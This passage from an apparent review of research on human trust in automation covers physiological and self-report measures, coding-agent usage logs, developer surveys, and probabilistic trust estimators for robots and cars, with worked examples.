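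Self-report labels at least come from the user. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded brain waves, blood flow, skin conductance, heartbeat, breathing and gaze while 12 people checked a simulated system's claims about troop movements in satellite images. The participants also reported their trust on a slider, and the researchers treated such reports as "ground truth". Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) asked participants in a similar task for a slider rating every 30 seconds (*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*). A model trained on such ratings could be useful when users are no longer asked for them, because it predicts what they would have answered. An accurate model will also reproduce any bias in the answers, such as users overstating their trust to be polite.

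### New people and new tasks

The model by Rindfuss and colleagues predicted 64% of the variation in trust ratings on trials it had not seen, but those trials came from the same 12 people whose data trained it. Some people always sweat more or give higher ratings than others, so a model may partly learn to identify each person and predict their usual rating, which would not help with a stranger. Rindfuss and colleagues leave testing on new people to future work.

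Akash and colleagues tested whether their 12 common features suited people whose data had not been used to choose them. Average accuracy for these 12 people was 73%, about the same as for the others. But each person's classifier was still trained on their own data, so the result does not show that a sensor would work on a new user without a training session. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) sets a stricter standard by considering only models that work across users, and warns that generalising from signals such as skin conductance is known to be difficult.

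Applying a model to a new task may be harder still. Qin and colleagues' model relied on many brain regions and frequencies, and they note that earlier research links some of the same frequencies to workload and attention. If distrust leads people to check more during a task, a model could learn to detect the effort of checking. It might then indicate a loss of trust when a task is hard, even if the person still trusts the system. There is little evidence about which signals carry over from one technology to another. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a review of this question, found only eleven studies that manipulated trust in automation and reported where in the brain activity changed with it.

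Walker and colleagues propose judging measures of trust by their objectivity, reliability and validity, and conclude that existing methods often lack all three. Objectivity means that different researchers would get the same result. Although a machine makes brain recordings, the results can depend on researchers' judgement. Stites and colleagues had to choose the time windows after looking at the average responses, and set each participant's threshold for discarding noisy data by eye. They discarded 21.5% of trials on average, and 76.7% for one participant.

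A reliable measure gives consistent results. De Visser et al. found an error-related negativity when people watched an algorithm's mistakes, but Stites and colleagues did not, although they based their experiment on the earlier one. Walker and colleagues consider validity the most important of the three criteria. A gaze recording can accurately show where a driver looked and still be a poor measure of trust, if the driver was looking at the phone because a message had arrived. Walker and colleagues suggest that researchers consider combining eye tracking with questionnaires, which could help distinguish a trusting driver from a distracted one.

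## What is seen outside the laboratory: usage logs, surveys and interviews

In a typical experiment, people spend about an hour using a machine that somebody else chose, and lose at most a small bonus if it fails. At work they have their own deadlines, habits and alternatives. Evidence from ordinary use can show whether the gaps between trust and reliance found in experiments also occur outside the laboratory.

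### Logs of a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the product's logs from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how people supervise it. At that time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could change the settings, including by switching on full auto-approval.

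People with fewer than 50 sessions with Anthropic's agent used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this gradual rise as a sign that trust accumulates. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Trust would therefore appear to grow with experience if estimated from approvals, but to shrink if estimated from interruptions.

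More interruptions need not mean less trust, because how often users interrupt an agent also depends on how they supervise it. If the agent is about to edit the wrong file, a user who approves each action can refuse the edit, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. So people who switch to auto-approval may interrupt more even if their opinion of the agent stays the same or improves.

This could account for the whole increase. Suppose, for illustration, that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they use auto-approval. If the share of turns on auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though people interrupt no more often in either mode. Measuring the interruption rate separately for each mode would test this explanation.

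Experienced users may also attempt harder work. Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks, and suspects that a disproportionate number of these tasks come from experienced users. Among its own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall does not prove that their trust grew, because someone who stops the agent at every mistake they notice will stop a better agent less often even if they trust it no more than before.

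The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These people may have been enthusiasts from the start, and people who disliked the agent may have left long before reaching 750. The share of sessions on auto-approval could therefore rise with experience even if no individual came to trust the agent more. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would avoid this problem.

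### When approval is a habit or a default

Users who approve an agent's actions by hand may not be judging them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a distrustful user has little reason to refuse them.

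Users reject the agent's plans much more often than its commands. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, reports that they reject 39% of plans. A plan sets out choices that the user may have opinions about, and changing it before the work starts takes little effort. A rejection may also be a request for one small change. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't mean that people trust the agent's commands but distrust its plans.

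From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of the product's subscription plans started in auto mode, in which the user does not have to approve each action. Before that date, users had to change a setting to let the agent work this way. Afterwards, many people would be using auto mode because they had never looked at the settings. A rise in automatic approval after August is therefore weaker evidence of trust than the earlier rise as users gained experience. Switching back to manual approval is more informative because it requires a decision.

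Logs also don't show why people give an agent more to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to know the subject of the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and the model used.

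Experts can check the result more easily, which makes it less risky to let the agent continue, and this may be why they hand over more. Their instructions may also keep the agent busy for longer. If reliance depended only on trust minus self-confidence, experts would presumably hand over less, because they have more reason to be confident in themselves. The effect of instructions is hard to separate from the measurement, because precise instructions were one of the signs the AI model used to identify expertise. The researchers could not ask users whether they had got what they wanted, and the logs contain no ratings of trust that could help decide between these explanations.

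### Surveys of developers

Surveys can ask the same people about both use and trust. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large one every year. Its 2025 survey collected 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). The figures on use below come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), those on trust and favourable views from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, and those on distrust from The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

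| Share of developers who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust the accuracy of the output | 31% | 46% |
| View AI tools favourably | over 70% | 60% |

Use rose by 17 percentage points while trust fell by 10. Part of the rise in use may come from a change in the survey question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow used to ask a yes-or-no question but in 2025 asked how often people used the tools. About 14% of respondents chose monthly or infrequent use. If all of them would have answered "no" to the old question, the 2025 figure would have been about 65%, slightly above the year before, so use would still not have fallen along with trust.

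The question about trust concerned accuracy, which is a judgement about the machine rather than trust itself. A developer who rates an AI's accuracy low may still trust it a good deal on some tasks and not at all on others. For example, a developer may think that an AI often makes mistakes and still find it useful for writing code, because running the code reveals many of the mistakes, but might refuse to let it change a customer database.

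The percentages are too large for the people who use AI and the people who distrust it to be entirely separate groups. In 2025, 79% used AI and 46% distrusted its accuracy. These add up to 125%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 25% did both. Solidity, a programming language project, surveyed its developers in the same year and found that 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in its output, which implies an overlap of at least 33%. The overlap could be as high as 46% in the first survey and 45% in the second, if everyone who expressed distrust also used AI.

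Stack Overflow replaced the trust question in 2026. Of the survey's 30,903 responses, 14,304 included an answer to the new question (Stack Overflow, 2026).

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
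| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and describes the total of 87% as a huge increase from 31% the year before (slightly lower than The Decoder's figure). This comparison is misleading because someone who said in 2025 that they distrusted the accuracy of AI could give the most popular answer in 2026 without having changed their mind. A person who checks everything can work with a very unreliable tool. The share with a favourable view of AI tools, which did not depend on the new question, rose only from 60% to 62%.

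The new answers do fit what people use AI for. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, among developers who work with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know and 61% to find bugs. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or repair systems already in service, where a mistake could affect customers. Trust and use may therefore match more closely when researchers ask about particular tasks, but these percentages don't show whether the people who trust AI with a task are the ones who use it for that task.

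People who use AI more often also tend to view it more favourably. In the 2026 survey, 71% of daily users viewed it favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. In a smaller survey about learning, reported in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier, compared with 47% of weekly users. So people who trust AI more seem to use it more, even though average trust fell in a year when average use rose. Both can happen if the tools disappoint everyone a little while employers press everyone to adopt them, since the people who trust the tools most may still use them most.

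Developers choose each year whether to answer the survey, so it is hard to tell how many individuals changed their minds. The number of professional developers who answered the question on use has ranged from 26,004 to 67,237. If enthusiasts skipped the 2025 survey, average trust could have fallen without anyone losing trust. People who use AI may also rely on it very little. In the survey about learning, only 1% used AI alone, and 58% used it together with technical documentation. Someone who asks an AI a question and then follows the documentation instead still counts as a user.

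### Students who ask for help at night

Interviewers can ask people why they use something they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, such as how a diode works. In each pair, one explanation came from a human source and the other from an AI, and some explanations were wrong. The students first saw the pairs without labels, then with correct labels and with swapped ones, in varying order. They chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence from 0 to 10 and described their reasoning aloud.

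The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but went to them less. They worried about seeming incompetent or being a nuisance. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another knew that AI made mistakes but liked consulting it without being judged, and admitted to using it more than they probably should.

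Pal and colleagues conclude that judgements of competence shape trust, that social factors such as privacy and availability shape reliance, and that the two may operate independently. Their sample of eight volunteers from one field, recruited through class forums and referrals, is too limited to establish this. It can show that some students fit this pattern, but not how common they are. The researchers also relied on students' accounts of their habits rather than counting how often they consulted an AI or a teaching assistant. A student might underestimate how often they consulted one, but clearly remember consulting the other because it was embarrassing.

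The finding about human experts also depends on how trust is defined. Pal and colleagues use Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and include beliefs about benevolence. A student who avoids a teaching assistant for fear of looking stupid is unwilling to be vulnerable to that person. By this definition, the student trusts the teaching assistant's knowledge but perhaps not their kindness, so we would expect the student to stay away. The finding about AI is less open to this objection, because the students doubted the AI's answers and used them anyway.

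### Choosing measures for real work

A software company can record approvals and interruptions as a by-product of running its service, but in an aircraft somebody has to decide what to measure and whether the crew can tolerate it. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten years of literature on self-report, behavioural and physiological measures for use in military aviation. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated how well each measure would suit the setting. The review recommends 28 measures, recommends another 23 with caution and rejects 6.

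These ratings are a reasonable way to choose candidate measures. A pilot can tell that a questionnaire would be a bad idea during a landing, but that doesn't show that the answers would track trust at a better moment. Ranes and colleagues call for tests of how well the measures perform in operation. Until someone runs those tests, the recommended measures look practical and have good research behind them, but they are not proven to work in a cockpit.

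In ordinary use, people can rely on a tool without trusting it. At least a quarter of the developers in the 2025 survey apparently used tools whose accuracy they distrusted in their own work, with no experimenter watching. Field evidence is much weaker on why they did so. A developer may use a distrusted tool because its work is easy to check, because an employer insists or because everyone else on the team uses it, and developers in all three situations would give the same survey answers.

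To separate causes like these, researchers would have to change one of them while people go on with their usual work. A company could choose at random which new users start with automatic approval, and ask all of them for an occasional trust rating. If the two groups gave similar ratings but supervised the agent very differently months later, the default setting would explain the difference better than trust. A university could similarly let some of the students ask teaching assistants questions anonymously during the day, and let others reach an assistant under their own name at 2 a.m. If only the anonymous service reduced their use of AI, fear of judgement would matter more than the time of day.

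## How a machine estimates trust from behaviour and occasional reports

A robot in the middle of a delivery has to estimate one person's trust from whatever that person does next. It can't assign settings to users at random and compare the groups months later, as a company can. It may see a decision every minute and a rating every half hour, or no ratings at all. Engineers have built many estimators for this situation, and most have the same parts, although the mathematics differs.

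### Predict, observe, update

An estimator starts from assumptions about how its user's trust changes from one step to the next, called the trust dynamics, and about how trust affects the user's actions. The second set of assumptions is the decision model, which gives the probability of each action at each level of trust. If the user also gives ratings, a self-report model gives the probability of each rating at each level of trust, which allows for noise in the answers.

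Lee and Moray developed an early model of how trust changes over time among operators of their pasteurisation plant. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, an operator's trust on one trial depends on their trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and any faults in both trials, and random disturbances. Because some trust carries over from the previous trial, one bad trial lowers trust but doesn't eliminate it.

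The estimator then repeats a loop:

1. Predict how trust has probably changed since the last step, given whether the robot succeeded or failed.
2. Observe what the user does and, if there is one, the user's rating.
3. Update the belief to take account of the observation, as the examiner did after the pupil's answer.

If b(T) is the probability that the estimator gives to trust level T, the two calculations are

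predict: b(T_new) = Σ P(T_new | T_old, outcome) × b(T_old)

update: b(T) becomes P(observation | T) × b(T) / total

The prediction sums over all the old levels of trust. The total in the update is the sum of P(observation | T) × b(T) over all levels, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The estimator uses a rating in the same way as an action. If no rating arrives, it skips that part of the update, so ratings can come at irregular times.

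### A robot that delivers medicine

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, built such an estimator for a simulated hospital. In each of 60 trials, participants either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by hand. They then counted coloured shapes, which stood in for sorting pills. Easy deliveries went to one room and hard ones to several, but the robot's success rate when it worked by itself was 75% for both kinds. After a failure, it displayed a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

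The researchers recruited 19 people online, excluded three who did not seem to take the task seriously, and fitted one model to the pooled choices of the other 16. The model has only two levels of trust, high and low. They used a standard algorithm to search for the probabilities that would make the recorded choices most likely.

| Fitted probability | If trust is high | If trust is low |
|---|---|---|
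| Chooses autonomy on an easy delivery | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Chooses autonomy on a hard delivery | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Has high trust next, after a success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Has high trust next, after a failure with a long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Has high trust next, after a failure with a denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Has high trust next, after steering by hand | 0.14 | 0 |

Suppose Nadia is a new user. The fitted probability that a participant starts with high trust is 0.06, perhaps because the robot sometimes failed during practice. Nadia lets the robot make an easy delivery, and it succeeds. She then lets it make a hard one.

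| Event | Calculation | Belief that trust is high |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.06 |
| Chooses autonomy, easy delivery | 0.06 × 1.00 / (0.06 × 1.00 + 0.94 × 0.51) | 0.11 |
| The robot succeeds | 0.11 × 1.00 + 0.89 × 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Chooses autonomy, hard delivery | 0.30 × 0.91 / (0.30 × 0.91 + 0.70 × 0.46) | 0.46 |

If the hard delivery then fails and the robot gives a long explanation, the belief drops to 0.39.

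The robot's success raised the estimate of Nadia's trust more than either of her choices did. Any estimate like this rests partly on the assumption that success builds trust, rather than on the user's behaviour. If the success did not impress Nadia, her later choices would correct the estimate only gradually.

### A belief of exactly zero

Suppose Nadia steers the robot by hand on an easy delivery. This choice has a probability of 1 − 1.00 = 0 under high trust. The update multiplies the belief in high trust by that zero, so the belief becomes 0 however high it was before. Even if ten successful easy deliveries in a row had raised it from 0.06 to 0.9995, it would fall to 0 if Nadia then clicked the wrong button once.

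The estimate would also stay there for as long as she kept steering by hand, because the fitted probability of regaining high trust after a manual delivery is zero too. It can recover only after she sends a robot out on its own again.

This certainty is an artefact of the fitting. A value of 1.00 means that the algorithm could attribute practically every manual choice on an easy delivery to low trust, but trusting people may still sometimes steer by hand out of curiosity or by mistake. If the true probability were 0.99, the estimator would still give a probability of about 98% that Nadia's trust had been high when she made the wrong click.

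Even then, the belief for the next trial would drop to 0.14, because in the fitted model, high trust collapses after most manual deliveries. The algorithm had few cases from which to learn this pattern, since trusting people steer by hand on only 9% of hard deliveries, according to the same model. A common remedy is to add a few imaginary observations of every possible event before fitting, which keeps all the probabilities above zero.

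### Whether the hidden state is trust

The algorithm fits a hidden two-level variable that explains the choices, but nothing in the calculation requires this variable to be trust. The scoring also gave participants a reason to choose one option over the other. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery earned 30. At a success rate of 75%, autonomy earned 12.5 points on average. It was a better choice than manual delivery only for someone who expected the robot to succeed more than 87% of the time. Yet even in the low-trust state, participants chose autonomy about half the time. They may have overestimated the robot or found steering boring. If their boredom varied over the hour, the hidden state could partly reflect it.

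The researchers therefore compared the hidden state with participants' ratings. After each trial, participants answered "How much do you trust the robot?" on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers did not use these ratings to fit the model, so any agreement is evidence that the hidden state reflects trust. After excluding one more participant, who always gave the same answer, they averaged the ratings and the beliefs over groups of three trials. The median belief in high trust rose with the rating. On the curve fitted to the medians, a rating of 3 corresponds to a belief of 0.16, 5 to 0.50 and 8 to 0.89. Mangalindan and colleagues call the estimates and the ratings "isomorphic" and conclude that the hidden state can be interpreted as trust.

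This claim is too strong, because a median doesn't show how far individual estimates stray. If five groups of trials with a rating of 8 had beliefs of 0.05, 0.10, 0.89, 0.95 and 0.99, the median would be 0.89, although two of the five estimates would be badly wrong. The curve could also arise without the estimator tracking changes in anyone's trust. Suppose half the participants always gave ratings around 8 and chose autonomy, while the others always gave ratings around 3 and steered by hand. The medians would rise in the same way, although nobody's trust had changed. To show that the estimator follows a person's trust, the researchers would need to compare the rises and falls in its estimates with that person's ratings.

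### OPTIMo and a model for each person

In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), a more personal estimator. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes how they tested it on data from 21 robotics researchers. The participants supervised a simulated drone that followed boundaries such as a highway or a coastline, and they could take over the steering with a gamepad. OPTIMo divides time into short windows, three seconds long in its fastest version, and uses five inputs.

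| Input | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| How often the drone fails to find the boundary | Predicts how trust changes |
| Whether the user takes over | Evidence about trust |
| Whether the user has been told to follow a new boundary | An innocent reason for taking over |
| Button presses for trust gained, lost or unchanged | Evidence about changes in trust |
| A trust rating after each session of about a minute | Evidence about the level of trust |

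The third input is sensible because a user who has to redirect the drone must take over even if they trust it completely. Without this input, OPTIMo would count the takeover as a sign of distrust.

OPTIMo represents trust as a number from 0 to 1, divides that range into 300 steps, and assigns a probability to each. It fits separate parameters for each user by alternating between estimating how the user's trust most plausibly changed over time and adjusting the parameters to match that estimate.

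In the model fitted to one participant, trust rises by 0.0064 for every three seconds the drone does well. It falls by 0.0118 when a failure begins and by 0.0089 for every further three seconds of failure, so the participant's estimated trust falls faster than it rises.

In the same participant's decision model, the probability of taking over depends on the level of trust, but even more on whether trust is changing. If trust is steady, the probability is nearly 1 at a trust of 0.80 and nearly 0 at 0.87. If trust is rising at the usual rate, the participant is unlikely to take over unless it is below about 0.43. If trust falls by as little as 0.004 in three seconds, a takeover is almost certain at any level. So a takeover by this person is mainly evidence that their trust has just dropped, and only weak evidence of its current level.

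Xu fitted each participant's model to the first five sessions and tested it on the other five. The three-second version predicted the trust ratings with a typical error of 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1. A slower version, with 150-second windows, had an error of 0.12. For each version, the predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants.

That third of participants is a better result than it seems, because each person gave only five ratings in the test sessions. With five pairs of numbers, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at the 10% level that Xu used. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among 21 people, and OPTIMo had seven. But Desai's much simpler method of adding up button presses had eight. OPTIMo has the advantage that its estimates are on the same scale as the ratings, unlike a running total.

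An estimate of trust based on takeovers alone can miss changes in trust. When participants flew the same routes a second time, they took over about as often as they had the first time, but their trust ratings were significantly different.

### Kalman filters and running counts

The Michigan engineers who estimated drivers' trust from gaze and behaviour used a Kalman filter. This is a version of the loop for quantities that vary continuously and whose errors follow bell curves. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* applies one to people's driving behaviour in different traffic events. The filter stores only a best estimate and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. When an observation arrives, the update is

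new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

K = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of observation)

Suppose the predicted trust is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the user then gives a rating of 0.80. If ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.10, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.70. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20, K is 0.2 and the estimate rises only to 0.64.

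This calculation is quick, and it suits measurements such as the share of time a driver watches the road. It suits yes-or-no decisions less well, because their errors do not follow a bell curve. A bell curve also has no upper or lower limit, so an estimate near 1 can exceed the top of the scale unless the designers cap it.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, keep predicted trust between 0 and 1 by modeling it with a beta distribution, which is defined only on that range. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and the predicted trust is α / (α + β). Each success by the robot adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a separate fixed amount to β.

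Suppose α is 60 and β is 40, so trust is 0.60. Each success adds 20 to α, and each failure adds 50 to β. One success would raise trust to 0.67, while one failure would lower it to 0.40. After ten successes trust is 0.87, and a failure then lowers it only to 0.74. Trust therefore becomes more stable with experience, as earlier studies had found. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.78 rather than 0.90 because a failure counts for more than a success.

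In a test of the model, 39 people each completed 100 trials with simulated surveillance drones and rated their trust after every trial. To estimate each person's trust, the model used typical parameter values from the other 38 people, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its average error was 0.072. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials, so designers can weigh the accuracy gained from more frequent ratings against the added interruptions.

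On the same data, OPTIMo had an error of 0.139, but Guo and Yang had removed its behavioural inputs, including takeovers, so that all the models they compared would use the same information. The result shows that Guo and Yang's rule for trust dynamics suited these data better, but the comparison did not test whether behavioural inputs improve trust estimates.

The beta model predicts trust from the robot's record and the user's occasional ratings. It does not use the user's behaviour, which the delivery model combines with the robot's record. The beta model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes, which Guo and Yang acknowledge as a limitation. With the numbers above, a robot that succeeded 100 times and then broke down completely would have to fail 41 times in a row before the predicted trust dropped below 0.5. Most people would surely stop trusting it sooner. A new rating would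 correct the estimate, but someone would have to ask the user for one.

Some participants did not fit the model. Four, whom Guo and Yang call disbelievers, almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did. Others, whom they call oscillators, gave ratings that swung up and down throughout.

### What drives reliance in different people

Trust is also hard to estimate from behaviour because it may influence one person's decisions and hardly affect another's. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, looked for such differences among 16 people in a driving simulator. Participants could switch the car's automation on and off at any time, but did not know that it could drive the whole route without error. The route led past construction zones, and at some intersections the simulation paused so that participants could rate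 their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload.

The researchers assumed that a driver uses the automation if trust is above one threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third. They fitted these thresholds separately for each driver and recorded which ones the driver's estimated state ever crossed.

| States that crossed a threshold | Number of drivers |
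|---|---|
| Trust only | 6 |
| Perceived risk only | 3 |
| Trust and perceived risk | 2 |
| Trust and workload | 1 |
| None | 4 |

The three drivers in the second row seem to switch the automation off because of danger on the road, not because their trust has changed. An estimator designed for the average driver would wrongly lower its estimate of their trust at every construction zone.

The groups are less certain than the table suggests. For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model described reliance correctly more than 80% of the time, but for one driver in the first row and one in the second it was right only about 60% of the time. For seven drivers whom the model fitted well, the researchers also refitted it to the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second. Its accuracy ranged from 36% to 100% and exceeded 80% for four of the seven. One of the poor predictions was for a driver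 who reported the same workload throughout the first half, so there were no changes in workload to fit the model to.

Thresholds make personal ratings easier to interpret. If a driver usually switches the automation on when their trust is above 0.7, then a rating of 0.6 means they are close to using it.

*Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability (2026)* describes models that use people's body behaviour to predict how they prefer a robot to move around them. The most important indicators varied between participants, which is another reason to build a separate model for each person.

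### Sets of possible states

A short drive provides too little data to fit probabilities for one person. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, therefore replace the probabilities with a set of states the driver could be in. They assume only that the errors in the model and in the ratings stay within limits, which they estimate for each driver.

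In an invented example that tracks only trust, the set of possible values initially runs from 0.60 to 0.70. Trust can drift by up to 0.02 a second, so after five seconds the set runs from 0.50 to 0.80. The driver is using the automation, which they do only when their trust is at least 0.65, so the estimator cuts the set to 0.65–0.80. The driver then reports a trust of 0.75, with a possible error of 0.05 either way, and the set shrinks to 0.70–0.80.

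If the driver had reported 0.40 instead, no value would fit both the set and the report. The real estimator treats such a contradiction as a sign that its model of the driver is wrong, so it switches to a wider set and refits the model at the next report. Refitting takes around eight seconds on a desktop computer. This safeguard is useful because an estimator that uses probabilities can keep using a poor model without any obvious sign of trouble.

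The researchers tested the method on 20 people in the same kind of simulator. They excluded two who crashed and three who never switched between automatic and manual driving during the first part of the drive. The estimator could not learn what would make those three switch. This is a serious gap, because a driver who never turns the automation off may be the one whose overtrust matters most.

For 11 of the remaining drivers, at least 75% of their later reports were consistent with the set. The percentages suggest that each driver gave only about three to five reports in that part of the test, so 75% probably means three out of four. Consistency is also easy to achieve with a large set, since a set containing every possible state would be consistent with any report. For four drivers, all the later reports were consistent. The sets for one of them covered only 0.4% of the possible states on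 average, which is impressive, but those for two others covered 34% and 38%, so many states remained possible.

The estimator tracks only the states that seem to influence a driver's reliance. If a driver reacts to risk alone, it estimates perceived risk but not trust. This is reasonable for predicting when the driver will take over, but a designer who wants to know whether the driver trusts the car would have to ask the driver.

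The researchers also used the sets to predict reliance up to a minute ahead. They measured accuracy with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if predicted reliance is always higher when the driver uses the automation than when they do not. They compared the method with a model that received no new observations and with a particle filter, which tracks 1,000 guesses about the driver's state and gives more weight to those that fit the driver's behaviour.

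| Average score | 15 seconds ahead | 60 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No new observations | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Particle filter | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Set-based estimator | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The set-based estimator had the highest average score at every prediction distance. Predictions for a minute ahead were better than those for 15 seconds, which is odd because the near future is normally easier to predict. The scores varied widely between drivers, so some of these differences may be due to chance. At 60 seconds, the median score was 0.87 for the set-based estimator and 0.82 for the model without new observations, a much smaller gap than the one between their averages.

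### One model for each person, or one for each type

A model fitted to one person needs data from that person, which a new user has not yet supplied. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tried sorting people into types instead. Fifty-one participants supervised a simulated group of robots that searched for survivors. They filled in a questionnaire before each session, then pressed a button whenever their trust changed. Each press moved their recorded trust up or down by 5 percentage points. Engineers call this event-triggered sampling, because the estimator receives new data when something changes and not at fixed intervals. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused.

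The model compares how quickly the robots have found survivors recently with their pace over the whole session. It uses one rule for trust when recent performance is worse than expected and another when it is as good or better. Trust can therefore fall faster than it rises, or the reverse.

The researchers fitted a model to each participant and found three clusters. In the largest, with 59% of participants, trust responded in roughly similar ways to good and bad performance. About 33% were "pessimistic", meaning their trust fell quickly and recovered slowly, and 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. The common claim that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain would describe only about a third of these participants.

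The data may not support such clear labels. In the pessimistic cluster's model, the number that multiplies performance is negative under both rules. Taken literally, this means that finding survivors faster lowers trust, unless the change is large enough to switch the model from one rule to the other. Few people can have reacted that way. It seems more likely that this cluster's button presses had little to do with the performance measure and that the algorithm fitted noise.

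When Williams and colleagues tested the models on each participant's second session, the largest error was smaller for personal models than for a single model of the whole population, and smaller still for the models of the pessimistic and optimistic clusters. They suggest that the personal models had adapted too closely to one session, while each cluster's model learned from more people. That is plausible, but the comparison may be unfair because the optimistic cluster contained only about four people. If the researchers tested its model on only those four, the largest error would tend to be smaller than the largest among fifty people. Average errors would make a better comparison.

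A machine using a cluster model would also have to classify each new user. The researchers sorted people by parameters fitted to a whole session, so the machine would need some time with a new user to identify them as, for example, an optimist.

### How to check an estimate of something hidden

Nobody can compare these estimates with trust itself, so Xu scores OPTIMo only on how well it predicts takeovers, button presses and ratings. All the other estimators have the same limit, and an estimator can predict any of these observations well without estimating trust accurately.

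Ratings often change slowly. If an estimator receives a rating of 0.70 and predicts 0.71 for the next one, it will usually be nearly right, but so would a program that repeated the last rating. Errors from different experiments are also hard to compare. The beta model's error of 0.072 and OPTIMo's 0.16 come from different tasks and rating schedules, and any estimator will look accurate on people whose trust barely changes. On the same data, an estimator should therefore have to beat simple baselines such as the last rating, the person's average rating and the robot's recent success rate.

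Behaviour presents a similar problem, because a model can match it without estimating trust correctly. In the 2025 driving study, the model described two drivers' reliance with 100% accuracy, although none of their estimated states crossed a threshold. Neither driver ever switched between relying and not relying, so a program that always gave the same answer would have been just as accurate without estimating trust.

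Researchers can check predicted probabilities against what people do. Before Nadia's hard delivery, the delivery model puts her probability of choosing autonomy at 0.30 × 0.91 + 0.70 × 0.46, or about 59%. If the model is right, about 59% of people with the same history should choose autonomy. Finding this percentage would not confirm the 30% probability of high trust, because other combinations of hidden states and decision rules also give 59%. Renaming the two states "bored with steering" and "happy to steer" would not change any prediction about choices.

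Researchers can partly test an estimator on simulated users whose trust is known at every step. They give the estimator only the users' actions and ratings, then compare its estimates with the known trust. If the simulated users sometimes made mistakes, this test would immediately expose the problem with Nadia's wrong click. It would not show whether real people follow the assumed rules.

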